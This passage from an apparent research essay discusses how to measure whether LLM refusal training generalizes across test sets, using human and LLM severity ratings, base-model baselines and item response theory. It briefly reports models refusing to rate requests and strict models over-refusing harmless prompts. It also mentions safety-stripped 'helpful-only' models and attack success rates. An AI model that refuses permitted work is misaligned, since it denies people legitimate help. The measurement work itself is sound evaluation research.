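The median doesn't help, since it is also 5 for both requests. A majority vote among three raters is worse, because the address request would be labeled severe or mild depending on which three people rated it.

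Clearer instructions can remove some disagreements between raters. If they tell raters to assume the most harmful realistic use, most raters will probably picture the stalker and give higher scores. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to reflect a real difference in values.

### Language models as raters

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to score severity and checked its scores against those of 35 people, who each rated 20 random samples. GPT-4o matched the majority vote 93.9 percent of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.90. The correction matters when one label dominates. For whether a response was relevant, raw agreement was almost as high, at 93.3 percent, but kappa was only 0.63, because most responses were relevant and chance alone would have produced about 82 percent agreement. The severity result is encouraging, but a majority vote hides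 disagreement among the annotators, and the paper does not report how often they agreed with one another.

Other comparisons between model and human ratings are less favourable. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared harmfulness rankings by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B with rankings by pairs of students. Both groups ranked three small models' responses to 984 prompts. On a measure of overlap between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, the large models scored 0.53 to 0.60 with the students but 0.70 to 0.79 with one another, so agreement among models is weak evidence that they rate as people do. Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed their overlap with the students.

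The human rankings were also an imperfect standard. On 85 prompts that experts also ranked, the students' rankings had an overlap of 0.66 with the experts' and 0.67 with Claude's. Atil and colleagues also found that people judged more responses harmful than the models did. If people rated one test set and a model rated the other, the first could look more severe for that reason alone.

These rankings were of responses, and requests seem easier to rate. Hu and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with human ones using F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Averaged over the four severity levels, F1 was 0.745 for prompts and 0.356 for responses. Part of the gap arises because only seven of the human labels for responses were at the highest level, and GPT-5 matched none of them. GPT-5 also often mistook refusals, safety advice and educational text for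 harmful content. Adding examples from the same data to its instructions did not close the gap.

Even for prompts, GPT-5's mistakes depended on the topic. It detected violence in 11.5 percent of the prompts that the annotators had marked as nonviolent, but detected sexual content in only 0.5 percent of those they had marked as nonsexual. The annotators agreed with only 37 percent of its "medium" labels for violence. If GPT-5 is the rater, a held-out set with many prompts that merely mention weapons or fighting could look more severe than it is.

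A single model score also can't show how much people disagree about a request's severity. GPT-4.1's predictions for individual raters in *PLURIHARMS* were off by an average of 26 points out of 100. Showing it 100 ratings by the same person reduced the error to 20 points, while showing it average ratings reduced the error only to 25. Much of this error is unavoidable when people give the same prompt different scores, so it doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 estimates the average badly. But an analyst who wants to measure disagreement has to collect ratings from people.

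Some models also refuse to give some ratings. Claude Opus 4 refused to predict 15 percent of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11 percent. If a model mostly refuses to rate the worst requests, leaving out the unrated requests will make a test set look milder than it is.

### A protocol for two test sets

Suppose a team has 300 in-distribution and 300 held-out requests. It needs separate scores for severity, ambiguity and clarity of malice, which it can get from three questions:

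- For severity: "If an assistant answered this fully and accurately, and someone used the answer in the most harmful realistic way, how bad would the result be?" Raters answer from 0 to 10, with the level descriptions from Shi and colleagues as a guide.
- For ambiguity: "Should an assistant refuse this request?" Raters answer yes or no. The share of raters in the minority is the request's ambiguity, from 0 percent when all agree to 50 percent when they divide evenly.
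- For clarity of malice: "Does the wording state a harmful purpose?" Raters choose between "openly", "by hints" and "not at all".

A different group should answer the question about malice, because hostile wording may lead people to overrate the consequences. If a request is disguised by a story or euphemisms, the severity raters can see a plain restatement instead. Shi and colleagues did something similar. They had GPT-4o score only the openly worded versions of their requests and gave the disguised versions the same scores. This works only if the disguise doesn't change the substance of the request, so someone should compare the two versions first.

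Ten raters per request is a reasonable minimum for measuring ambiguity. If the public is evenly divided on a request, three raters will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, while ten will split 8 to 2 or more unevenly only about 11 percent of the time. Severity scores from ten raters are still noisy enough to weaken matching, so the team should have new people rate the matched requests again.

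The team can hide which set a request comes from by removing labels and distinctive formatting, then test whether people can still tell the sets apart, as Zhang and colleagues did with their arithmetic problems. Every rater should see 75 requests from each set in a random order, so that strictness and fatigue affect both sets' scores about equally. If raters finished one set before starting the other, someone who had just read dozens of weapons requests might judge a scam too leniently.

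Each batch should also contain a few obviously severe and obviously harmless requests, and instructions that test whether raters are paying attention. Li and colleagues asked raters to choose a score within a stated range on three items, and excluded 8 of 108 people for failing at least one of these checks.

The team should keep every individual score, not just the averages, with an anonymous code for the rater. It can then calculate the spread of scores for each request and use it in matching, for example by dividing each severity level into requests with narrow and wide spreads. It can also correct for strict and lenient raters. Before matching, the team should check chance-corrected agreement separately for each test set and severity level, since good agreement on the mildest and most severe requests can hide poor agreement on those in between.

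Getting ten ratings for each of 600 requests takes 6,000 answers per question, or 150 from each of 40 people. The raters in *PLURIHARMS* took a median of 65 minutes to rate 150 prompts and fill out a long questionnaire, or at most about 26 seconds per prompt, and earned $15 an hour. At that pace and pay, each question would cost about $650 before platform fees, and all three would cost about $2,000.

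## Untuned and target-trained models as reference points

Since severity ratings are a poor guide to which requests models refuse, evaluators can measure difficulty more directly by running both test sets on a second model. The base model's refusal rates give a starting point for each set. A model trained on the held-out source shows how high the refusal rate on that set could have gone. (A pool of other chat models can also supply difficulty estimates, though these partly reflect the models' own safety training.)

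### Measuring the change from the base model

Suppose the base model refuses 50 percent of the in-distribution requests and 20 percent of the held-out ones, and after safety training it refuses 92 and 72 percent. The generalization gap after training is 20 points, but the base model already had a gap of 30. Training raised refusals by 42 points on the in-distribution set and 52 on the held-out set, so by this measure it helped more on the held-out requests.

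Economists call this comparison "difference in differences". To study a new minimum wage, for example, they might compare the change in employment in the state that introduced it with the change in a neighbouring state. The method assumes that employment in the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In a refusal test, it assumes that safety training that generalized perfectly would improve both sets equally.

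The method also requires knowing what the safety training contained, which is rarely possible with released chat models. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) therefore concentrates on base models, which allow control over the training conditions. Released chat models are also not necessarily safe. The paper reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 percent of clearly harmful requests.

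Subtracting the base rates makes the result less precise, because it depends on four measured rates instead of two. With 300 requests in each set, the raw 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points. The 10-point difference between the gains has a margin of about 9 points, or somewhat less if the two models tend to refuse the same requests.

### Choosing a scale

"Improve both sets equally" can mean at least three things: the same gain in percentage points, the same proportional cut in compliance, or the same change in log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of refusals to compliant answers. On the in-distribution set, the odds of refusal rose from 50/50 = 1 to 92/8 = 11.5, an increase of 2.44 in log-odds. On the held-out set, they rose from 20/80 = 0.25 to 72/28 = 2.57, an increase of 2.33 in log-odds.

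| Scale | Change on in-distribution set | Change on held-out set | Held-out refusal rate if the changes were equal | Shortfall of the actual 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 42 | 52 | 62.0% | −10.0 points |
| Share of compliance removed | 84% | 65% | 87.2% | 15.2 points |
| Log-odds | 2.44 | 2.33 | 74.2% | 2.2 points |

The same four refusal rates can therefore show that the training worked better on the held-out requests, much worse, or about equally well.

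Each scale rests on a different assumption about how training works. Using percentage points treats a rise from 20 to 62 percent as equal to a rise from 50 to 92 percent. This fails near the ceiling, because a set that starts at 90 percent can't gain 42 points. Using the share of compliance removed assumes that every request the base model answers has the same chance of becoming a refusal, so the result is easy to interpret as the fraction of harmful answers that training prevented. However, this measure also counts answers to harmless prompts as failures. If a tenth of the held-out set is harmless prompts that both models answer, leaving them out raises the share from 65 to 74 percent.

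Log-odds never predict a refusal rate above 100 percent, but the same change in log-odds can raise the average refusal rates of two sets by different amounts, even if both start at the same rate. Suppose the base model refuses every request in one set half the time, while in another set it refuses half the requests 10 percent of the time and the other half 90 percent of the time. Both sets have a base rate of 50 percent. If training multiplies the odds of refusal by 11.5 for every request, the first set rises to 92 percent. The two groups in the second set rise to 56 and 99 percent, an average of 78 percent. The model then appears to have a 14-point generalization gap, although training had the same effect on the odds for every request.

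Evaluators can reduce both problems by sampling several base-model answers to each request and comparing requests with similar base refusal rates. When two groups start from the same rate, the same group shows the larger improvement on all three scales. Evaluators need enough samples per request to avoid the regression to the mean that affected ImageNet-v2.

If the starting rates differ a lot, evaluators should choose the scale before they see the trained model's results. Otherwise, they could report percentage points to make transfer look good or the share of compliance removed to make it look poor, and either figure would be arithmetically correct. The share of compliance removed is probably the best main measure when the concern is how many harmful answers the model still gives. Publishing all four refusal rates lets readers calculate the results on other scales.

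### Base models refuse too

Calibration of this kind assumes that a base model's refusals reflect the requests themselves, not safety training. In tests from 2024, three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused an average of 48 percent of 100 harmful instructions, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. Many researchers had assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. The scoring relied on stock phrases at the start of each response, so it may have missed some refusals.

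One possible reason untuned models refuse requests is that pretraining data now contain chatbot transcripts. This can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests and its training data predate ChatGPT. Its refusals were often short claims that it did not understand or could not help, which are common replies on the internet.

Newer base models can refuse far more. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models and their instruction-tuned versions on 200 direct harmful requests. The last three columns compare each pair on the three scales.

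| Model | Base refusal rate | Tuned refusal rate | Gain in points | Share of compliance removed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100.0% | 2.5 | 100% | Undefined |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 96.0% | 48.5 | 92% | 3.28 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.5% | 85.5% | 56.0 | 79% | 2.65 |

Tuning seems to have reduced compliance most for Ministral in percentage points, but most for Qwen as a share of the base model's compliance. Qwen's base model failed to refuse only five of the 200 requests, so tuning could change very little. A base model that refuses nearly every request can't show which of two test sets is harder.

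A low refusal rate doesn't imply a high rate of harmful answers. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refused 48.0, 35.2 and 15.6 percent of harmful requests from BeaverTails, a large safety dataset. On HarmBench, their attack success rates were 48.4, 32.7 and 42.1 percent. Llama-3-8B had both the highest refusal rate and the highest attack success rate. The different test sets may explain part of this, but many base-model responses also neither refuse nor help, so evaluators should record both rates.

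### Sensitivity to the prompt format

Because a base model continues text, its behaviour depends on what kind of document the prompt resembles. Pythia 12B, whose training data is publicly documented, refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant, and 100 percent when a system prompt described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Olmo-3-7B's rate of harmful answers to the same 200 unsafe prompts ranged from 0.2 to 42.4 percent with small changes in formatting.

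A base model therefore has no single refusal rate for an evaluator to subtract. In the earlier example, suppose a different format raised the base model's refusal rate on the held-out set from 20 to 50 percent and left the in-distribution rate unchanged. The share of held-out compliance removed would fall from 65 to 44 percent, even though the trained model had not changed. A format that affected both sets equally would distort the comparison less, but the effects may differ if, for example, one set contains long technical requests and the other short blunt ones, since these resemble different kinds of documents.

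The sensible precaution is to choose several plain formats in advance, use each for both sets, and report the range of results. If the held-out set looks worse than the in-distribution set under some formats and better under others, the base model's results can't establish how the two sets compare.

### Safety in the pretraining data

Some developers now build safety into pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web pages with explanatory context, turned others into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and added educational texts about ethics. They also tagged unsafe passages. Attacks on their base model succeeded 11 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a base model with standard pretraining. After safety tuning, both rates were close to zero.

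Safety tuning reduced harmful compliance by about 44 points from the base model in one case and 11 in the other, although both models ended at the same level. The second model had learned part of its safety behaviour before tuning. This can also distort comparisons between test sets. If the pretraining data contain many refusals of malware and fraud requests, the base model will refuse more often on an in-distribution set about those topics. Calibration would then count the effect of safety training as a sign that the set is easy. In the worked example, the base model's 30-point gap between the sets could arise this way, and the final 20-point gap could still be a real failure to generalize.

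Removing harmful text from the pretraining data doesn't reliably produce a safer model, and it is not an equivalent intervention. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on the web pages with the best safety score, its attack success rate rose from 38.8 to 43.8 percent. They measured this after safety tuning and a further round of training on arithmetic, so the result is better evidence of how well safety tuning lasts than of how the base model behaves. Still, an evaluator can't infer a base model's refusal rate from a statement that its developer filtered the data.

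Maini and colleagues also had to test their base models differently. They gave the base models harmful requests rewritten as the beginnings of texts to continue, while the tuned models got requests from ordinary safety benchmarks. The fall from 44 percent to nearly zero therefore reflects both the training and the change of test. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) later ran the completion prompts on three tuned models of the same size, including the one by Maini and colleagues, and again found attack success rates near zero, so the change of test is unlikely to explain most of the fall. For a comparison of two test sets, though, it is safer to give the base and trained models the same prompts.

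### When answers make no sense

Base models sometimes repeat the request or drift into unrelated text. SORRY-Bench counts gibberish as refusal, so such responses make a base model look safer than it is. If they are more common on one test set, perhaps because its requests are longer or more technical, that set will also seem easier to refuse. Safety training would then appear to achieve little on that set, because it would be replacing nonsense with real refusals, which are scored the same way.

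Other judges make the opposite mistake. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on multiple-choice science questions that require a one-letter answer. Some of the models then gave one-letter answers to safety questions too, and Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, labelled many of these answers unsafe. The harmfulness rate it assigned to Qwen-3-4B rose from 27.0 to 48.7 percent after the training, so someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the model had become much more dangerous.

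Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under another language model, in this case GPT-2, and high values often indicate nonsense. But a fluent reply can still be irrelevant to the request, so a judge with a separate label for incoherent or irrelevant responses would help more. The evaluator can then compare refusals among the remaining responses and state how many were excluded from each set.

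### Other models to start from

Turning a base model into a chat model includes training it to follow ordinary instructions, which can also change its refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on school arithmetic. Its harmfulness rate ended below that of the original chat model on SORRY-Bench, but above it on a selection of clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails. Training on harmless material can therefore move harmfulness rates on two test sets in opposite directions, and measuring the effect of safety training by comparison with the base model would wrongly include these changes.

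A developer who controls the training can avoid this by training a version on the same instruction data without the safety examples. Gupta and colleagues' control model, fine-tuned on ordinary harmless prompts, served a similar purpose. Such a model follows the chat format, so evaluators don't have to invent a prompt for it, and it differs from the safety-trained model only in the training under study. It still inherits any safety behaviour from pretraining. It also requires an additional training run, which may be trivial for a small research model and prohibitive for a large commercial one.

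Outsiders who have only a released chat model sometimes use a "helpful-only" version with the safety behaviour removed. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, compares Llama 3 chat models with such versions and measures compliance, accuracy and writing quality separately. Larger models were more accurate on hazardous chemistry, and they complied with dangerous requests far more often once their safeguards were removed. The toolkit multiplies accuracy by compliance, so a model that gives wrong answers scores lower than one that complies equally often but answers correctly.

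Helpful-only models are mainly useful for measuring how many requests a model can answer. Suppose a helpful-only version gives usable answers to 95 percent of the in-distribution requests but only 70 percent of the held-out ones, because the rest are too technical for it. The safety-trained model still answers 8 percent of the in-distribution requests and 28 percent of the held-out ones, and the judge counts everything else as refusal. Safety training has prevented 92 percent of the possible harmful answers in the in-distribution set, but only 60 percent in the held-out set. The raw gap of 20 points between the safety-trained model's answer rates makes transfer look better than it is, because 30 percent of the held-out requests would have counted as refused even without safety training.

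But if the helpful-only version answers nearly everything in both sets, its results can't show which requests are harder to refuse. Removing refusals may also work unevenly, leaving some in place on certain topics or damaging the model's writing. If the removal worked poorly on one set, that set would seem to contain questions the model couldn't answer.

### Training a model on the held-out source

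The opposite approach is to measure how well a model does on the held-out set after training on requests like those in it. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) use this approach in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets that test whether models cope with realistic changes in their data, such as photographs from new places. They argue that the usual gap between in-distribution and held-out scores mixes the effect of the change with the difficulty of the new test set. One task is to find heads of wheat in photographs. The heads are harder to tell apart in regions where wheat grows more densely, so a model could do worse on photographs from such a region even if it had trained on others from there.

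Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the test set fixed and change the training data. They describe three main comparisons for a model that performs poorly on new data:

- Train another model on the new source and test it there. This isolates the effect of the change in source, but a fair comparison requires as much training data from the new source as from the old one. None of the ten datasets had enough.
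- Train another model on a mixture of both sources and test it on the new one. This needs less new data, but the model has to fit both sources at once and may do worse than a specialist.
- Test the original model on fresh examples from its own source. This is cheap and corresponds to the usual in-distribution test, but it doesn't control for difficulty. It works best when someone has divided many similar sources at random, as with the camera traps in one of the datasets.

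In an experiment on wheat photographs, researchers replaced part of the training data with photographs from the regions used for testing. Accuracy on those regions was 63.3 percent with the mixed training data and 49.6 percent with the original data. Both models were tested on the same photographs, so a harder test set can't explain the 13.7-point difference.

The same design works for refusals. Suppose a third model, trained on as many requests from the held-out source as the original model had from its own, refuses 84 percent of the held-out test set. Of the original 20-point gap, the 8 points between 92 and 84 percent remain even after training on the held-out source, so they probably reflect milder, more ambiguous or otherwise harder requests. The other 12 points, between 84 and 72 percent, come from training on a different source. This comparison requires no severity ratings or reweighting,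 and it doesn't assume that base models are neutral.

Training a model on the held-out source requires requests that are not in the test set. If the source has only 300 requests and half go into training, the margin of error on the test grows by about 40 percent. A model trained on just 150 requests may also perform well below what is possible, which would make the held-out set look harder and the failure to generalize look smaller. Koh and colleagues had a mild version of the first problem with the wheat photographs. They had to use a slightly different test set to make room for the mixed comparison, and the original model scored 49.6 percent on it instead of 51.2 percent.

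### Combining the two reference points

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, apply both ideas to language models. They study reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, and test whether a model trained on one kind of instruction can judge another. For example, LLaMA-30B trained on Python programming instructions judged about 84 percent of US history questions correctly. But a low score on Spanish instructions might only mean that the model had seen little Spanish in pretraining, so Clymer and colleagues compare each score with what the model can achieve.

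Let *S* be a model's accuracy on the target data after training on the source data, and *T* its accuracy after training on the target data. Let *Z* be its accuracy without either kind of training, when it picks the response to which it assigns the higher probability. "Elicitation" is *S*/*T*, the fraction of the achievable accuracy that the model reaches. "Differential elicitation" is (*S* − *Z*)/*T*, which excludes the accuracy the model had before training.

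With refusal rates in place of accuracy, the worked example has *S* = 72, *T* = 84 and *Z* = 20 on the held-out set, so elicitation is 86 percent and differential elicitation is 62 percent. Differential elicitation is hard to compare across test sets because its maximum depends on *Z*. Perfect transfer would give 76 percent on the held-out set but only 46 percent on the in-distribution set, where *S* and *T* are both 92 and *Z* is 50. Dividing *S* − *Z* by *T* − *Z* instead of by *T* solves this, because perfect transfer then gives 100 percent on any set. By this measure, safety training achieved 52 of the 64 points available on the held-out set, or 81 percent.

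Clymer and colleagues found two ways in which *T* can be misleading. Training on the target data can teach a model new facts or skills, although the purpose is to show what it could already do. It can also teach a shortcut. In their datasets about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the correct answer always went with particular prompts, so a model could score well by recognizing the prompts. To limit these problems, they used no more than 650 target examples and removed those prompts from some of the data. They also tried seven training methods and took the best result for each target.

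Shortcuts are a serious risk in refusal tests. If every training example from the held-out source is harmful, a model can learn to refuse anything in that source's style. Its refusal rate might then reach 99 percent, making the original model seem to generalize badly by comparison. The training data should include harmless requests from the same source, and the evaluator should check that the target-trained model still answers other harmless requests in that style.

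Clymer and colleagues trained on the target data alone because adding the original data usually made the results worse. With SafeSwitch, however, the refusal head trained on both benchmarks did best on each.

The SafeSwitch results also show that the two reference points can lead to different conclusions about transfer. Relative to the untreated model, the head trained on TrustLLM cut compliance by the same proportion on both benchmarks, which suggests perfect transfer. On SORRY-Bench, however, it fell 16.2 points short of the target-trained head, which was trained on that benchmark.

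Part of that shortfall may arise because SORRY-Bench is better training material. We can estimate how much from the results on TrustLLM, where the TrustLLM head did 0.95 points worse than the SORRY-Bench head. If familiarity with a benchmark adds the same number of points on both, and so does the better training material, then familiarity accounts for 7.6 points (the average of 16.2 and −0.95) and the better material for the other 8.6. The estimate depends on using percentage points, and compliance on TrustLLM had less room to fall. Any overlap between the heads' training and test requests would also make the 7.6 points too high.

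## Estimating difficulty from the answers of many models

A single reference model gives only a rough measure of difficulty, because its refusals depend on its own quirks as well as on the requests. Running both test sets on a large pool of models averages out many of these quirks. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, turns the pool's answers into a difficulty score for each request. But most pools consist of chat models with safety training. If that training skipped the same topics in all of them, a shared failure to generalize to those topics will appear as difficulty in the scores.

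### The two-parameter model

Difficulty depends on which models fail an item as well as on how many do, as Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. Item response theory therefore estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the models together. In a refusal test, ability means the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The two-parameter model gives the probability that a model refuses a request as

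P(refusal) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, and *b* and *a* are the request's difficulty and discrimination. (*a* and *b* had different meanings in earlier formulas.) A model refuses a request half the time when its ability equals the request's difficulty. Discrimination sets how quickly the probability of refusal changes with ability around that point.

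| Request | *a* | *b* | Refusals at *θ* = 0 | Refusals at *θ* = 1 | Refusals at *θ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −1 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Hard, low discrimination | 1 | 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Hard, high discrimination | 3 | 1 | 5% | 50% | 95% |

The two hard requests have the same difficulty, but the last one separates strict models from lenient ones much better. Analysts don't know any of these values in advance, so they use software to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed refusals most probable. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they usually set the pool's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

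### Comparing two prompt sets on one scale

If the same models answer both test sets, every request gets a difficulty on one scale. An analyst can then pair requests of equal difficulty, stratify them by difficulty, or predict how often a new model will refuse the held-out requests.

Suppose every request has a discrimination of 1. Half of the in-distribution requests have a difficulty of −2 and half −1, while half of the held-out requests have a difficulty of −1 and half 1. A new model refuses 92 percent of the in-distribution set, which corresponds to an ability of 1. At that ability it should refuse 69 percent of the held-out set, but it refuses only 60 percent. The difference in difficulty explains 23 points of the 32-point generalization gap, leaving 9 unexplained. Estimating the model's ability separately gives 1.0 from the in-distribution set and 0.5 from the held-out set.

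Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how much a mismatch in difficulty can distort the score difference between two models. The same reasoning applies to one model's scores on two sets. The part of the gap due to difficulty is at most the steepest slope of the model's refusal curve times the average distance that requests in one set would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the other set. In the example, the slope is 0.25 and the distance is 1.5, so difficulty could explain at most 37.5 percentage points. This limit is loose, but if it were small, matching on difficulty wouldn't be worth the effort.

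A team can add new requests to the scale without refitting everything by running the pool on each one, keeping the abilities fixed and estimating only the difficulty. With equal discriminations, the best estimate is the difficulty at which the expected number of refusals equals the observed number. For example, if models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 each answer a request ten times and refuse it 15 times in total, its difficulty is 1.

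Sun and colleagues used this method to fill gaps in mathematics and other capability benchmarks. A language model rewrote existing questions, and the researchers kept the versions closest to a target difficulty. The estimated difficulty of these versions differed from the target by an average of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true differences are probably larger, because the researchers used the same estimates to choose the questions. Still, a safety team could use this procedure to write held-out requests at the difficulties it needs.

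The models tested on the two sets can differ, as long as enough models are tested on both. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a similar formula to put 179 models and 38 capability benchmarks on one scale, although most models had been tested on only some of the benchmarks. They assumed that a single number can describe a model's capability. This fitted the results fairly well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images.

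### Whether safety benchmarks share a scale

The assumption of a single ability seems weaker for safety. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran 192 chat models on eight benchmarks. After they removed items with no usable variation, 5,067 remained. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each chat model eight ability scores. For the 134 chat models with complete data, they used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations among the scores.

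One factor explained 47 percent of the variance in ability, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the three factors as follows:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, a set of harmful requests in unusual literary styles. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, falls at the opposite end.
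- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Do-Not-Answer.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a set of health-related prompts.

AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and a researcher might well use one as the in-distribution set and the other as the held-out set. But they fall on different factors, which have a correlation of 0.65. Models one standard deviation above the pool's average on refusal strictness would, on average, be only 0.65 standard deviations above it on contextual harm. They would refuse about 64 percent of contextual-harm requests of average difficulty (with a discrimination of 1), whereas an analyst who assumed a single ability would expect 73 percent. If the analyst tested one such model, the 9-point shortfall would look like a weakness of that model, although it is typical of models that score well on refusal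 strictness.

The separation between AdvBench and HarmBench may be partly an artefact of scoring. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that detect refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that agreed poorly with human annotators in the SORRY-Bench tests. Unusual refusal wording alone could make a model score badly on both. Scoring the AdvBench answers with HarmBench's judge and repeating the analysis would largely settle this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only the finding that there are at least two factors as robust.

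A single difficulty scale may not be enough even for HarmBench alone. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* fitted item response models to the answers of 81 models and tested how well each predicted answers left out of the fit. The two-parameter model with a single ability gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 63 percent, and the best single-ability version gave them 72 percent. Using separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and copyright requests raised this to 77 percent. Analysts should check whether one ability predicts left-out answers about as well as several before they match on a single difficulty score. If it doesn't, they can match within each kind of request, provided both sets contain it.

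### How many models the estimates need

Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, while even a large study of language models has only a few hundred. With so few, the estimates can be badly wrong. If a request divides the pool perfectly into strict models that refuse it and lenient ones that don't, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. If nearly every model refuses a request, its estimated difficulty can drift towards minus infinity.

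Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this instability by dividing their pool in half, picking the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and re-estimating those items' discrimination using the other. The items kept only 28 percent of their original discrimination on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench. Regularization, which pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values, raised these figures to 68 and 76 percent. Unregularized estimates are therefore a poor basis for choosing individual requests.

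Difficulty is also hard to estimate when most models refuse a request. For a request with a discrimination of 1, the standard error of a difficulty estimate from 134 models is about 0.19 if half of them refuse, but 0.36 if 93 percent do. Safety benchmarks contain many requests that nearly all models refuse, and matching on these noisy estimates can cause the same regression to the mean that made ImageNet-v2 too hard.

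Asking each model the same question many times reduces noise but does not add independent test-takers, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Different versions of one model also add little independent information. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 leaderboard models to study MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and found that they included only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of model family and size.

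### Short tests and mislabelled items

Running hundreds of models on two full test sets is expensive, so researchers have tried using fewer items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested an adaptive method on six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models each. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and chooses the item that should give the most information about it, meaning one with high discrimination and a difficulty close to that ability. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items were enough to rank unfamiliar models almost as the full benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

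The savings were at least 80 percent wherever the adaptive method reached a correlation of 0.9. But random selection did just as well on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection reached 0.9 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method had reached only 0.82 after 3,000.

These short tests are good for ranking models but unsuitable for measuring a raw generalization gap, because the chosen items are not representative of the full set. Ability scores can also exaggerate small differences. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models gave safe answers more than 95 percent of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues illustrate the extra resolution with scores of 95.7 and 99.9 percent, a difference of 42 items out of 1,000.

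A difficulty score can also conceal a wrong label. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for items on which more capable models were *less* likely to match the official answer. They used a four-parameter model,

P(match) = *c* + (*d* − *c*)σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)),

where *c* is the lowest possible probability of a match and *d* the highest. For each item, they compared a fit with *d* fixed at 1, in which the strongest models should match the label, with a fit with *d* fixed at 0, in which they should not. They applied this to the answers of 114 models on seven preference and multiple-choice benchmarks. Of the 200 items that most favoured *d* = 0, 95 percent were mislabelled, according to reference labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from several models' judgments.

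The method may not work as well for finding harmless prompts in a refusal test. It relies on the highest-scoring models usually being right, but here the models that score highest are the strictest, and they tend to refuse harmless prompts too. Ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. A harmless prompt that only over-cautious models refuse would look like a very difficult harmful request, so people still need to read the prompts with the highest difficulty scores.

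### Effective robustness

Many developers publish only total scores, so an evaluator can't estimate the difficulty of individual requests but can still compare the totals of many models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure called effective robustness. They plotted each image classifier's accuracy on a standard test set against its accuracy on a new one and fitted a line through 78 ordinary models. A model above the line does better on the new set than its accuracy on the standard set predicts.

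Applied to refusals, the line predicts a held-out refusal rate from the in-distribution rate *x*:

expected held-out rate = σ(*w* logit(*x*) + *c*), where logit(*x*) is the log-odds of *x*.

The analyst fits *w* and *c* to the baseline models. Effective robustness is the new model's actual held-out refusal rate minus the rate predicted by the fitted line. Suppose *w* is 1 and *c* is −1.2, and a new model refuses 92 percent of the in-distribution set and 72 percent of the held-out set. The line predicts a held-out rate of 77.6 percent, so the model's effective robustness is −5.6 points. The other 14.4 points of its 20-point gap are expected for a model with its in-distribution score.

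On this scale, a straight line fitted to image models' in-distribution accuracy explained almost all of the variation in their accuracy on ImageNet-v2, and few special training methods moved a model above the line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar lines on several other pairs of image sets, using the closely related probit scale. Changing a model's size or training time usually moved it along the line rather than above it.

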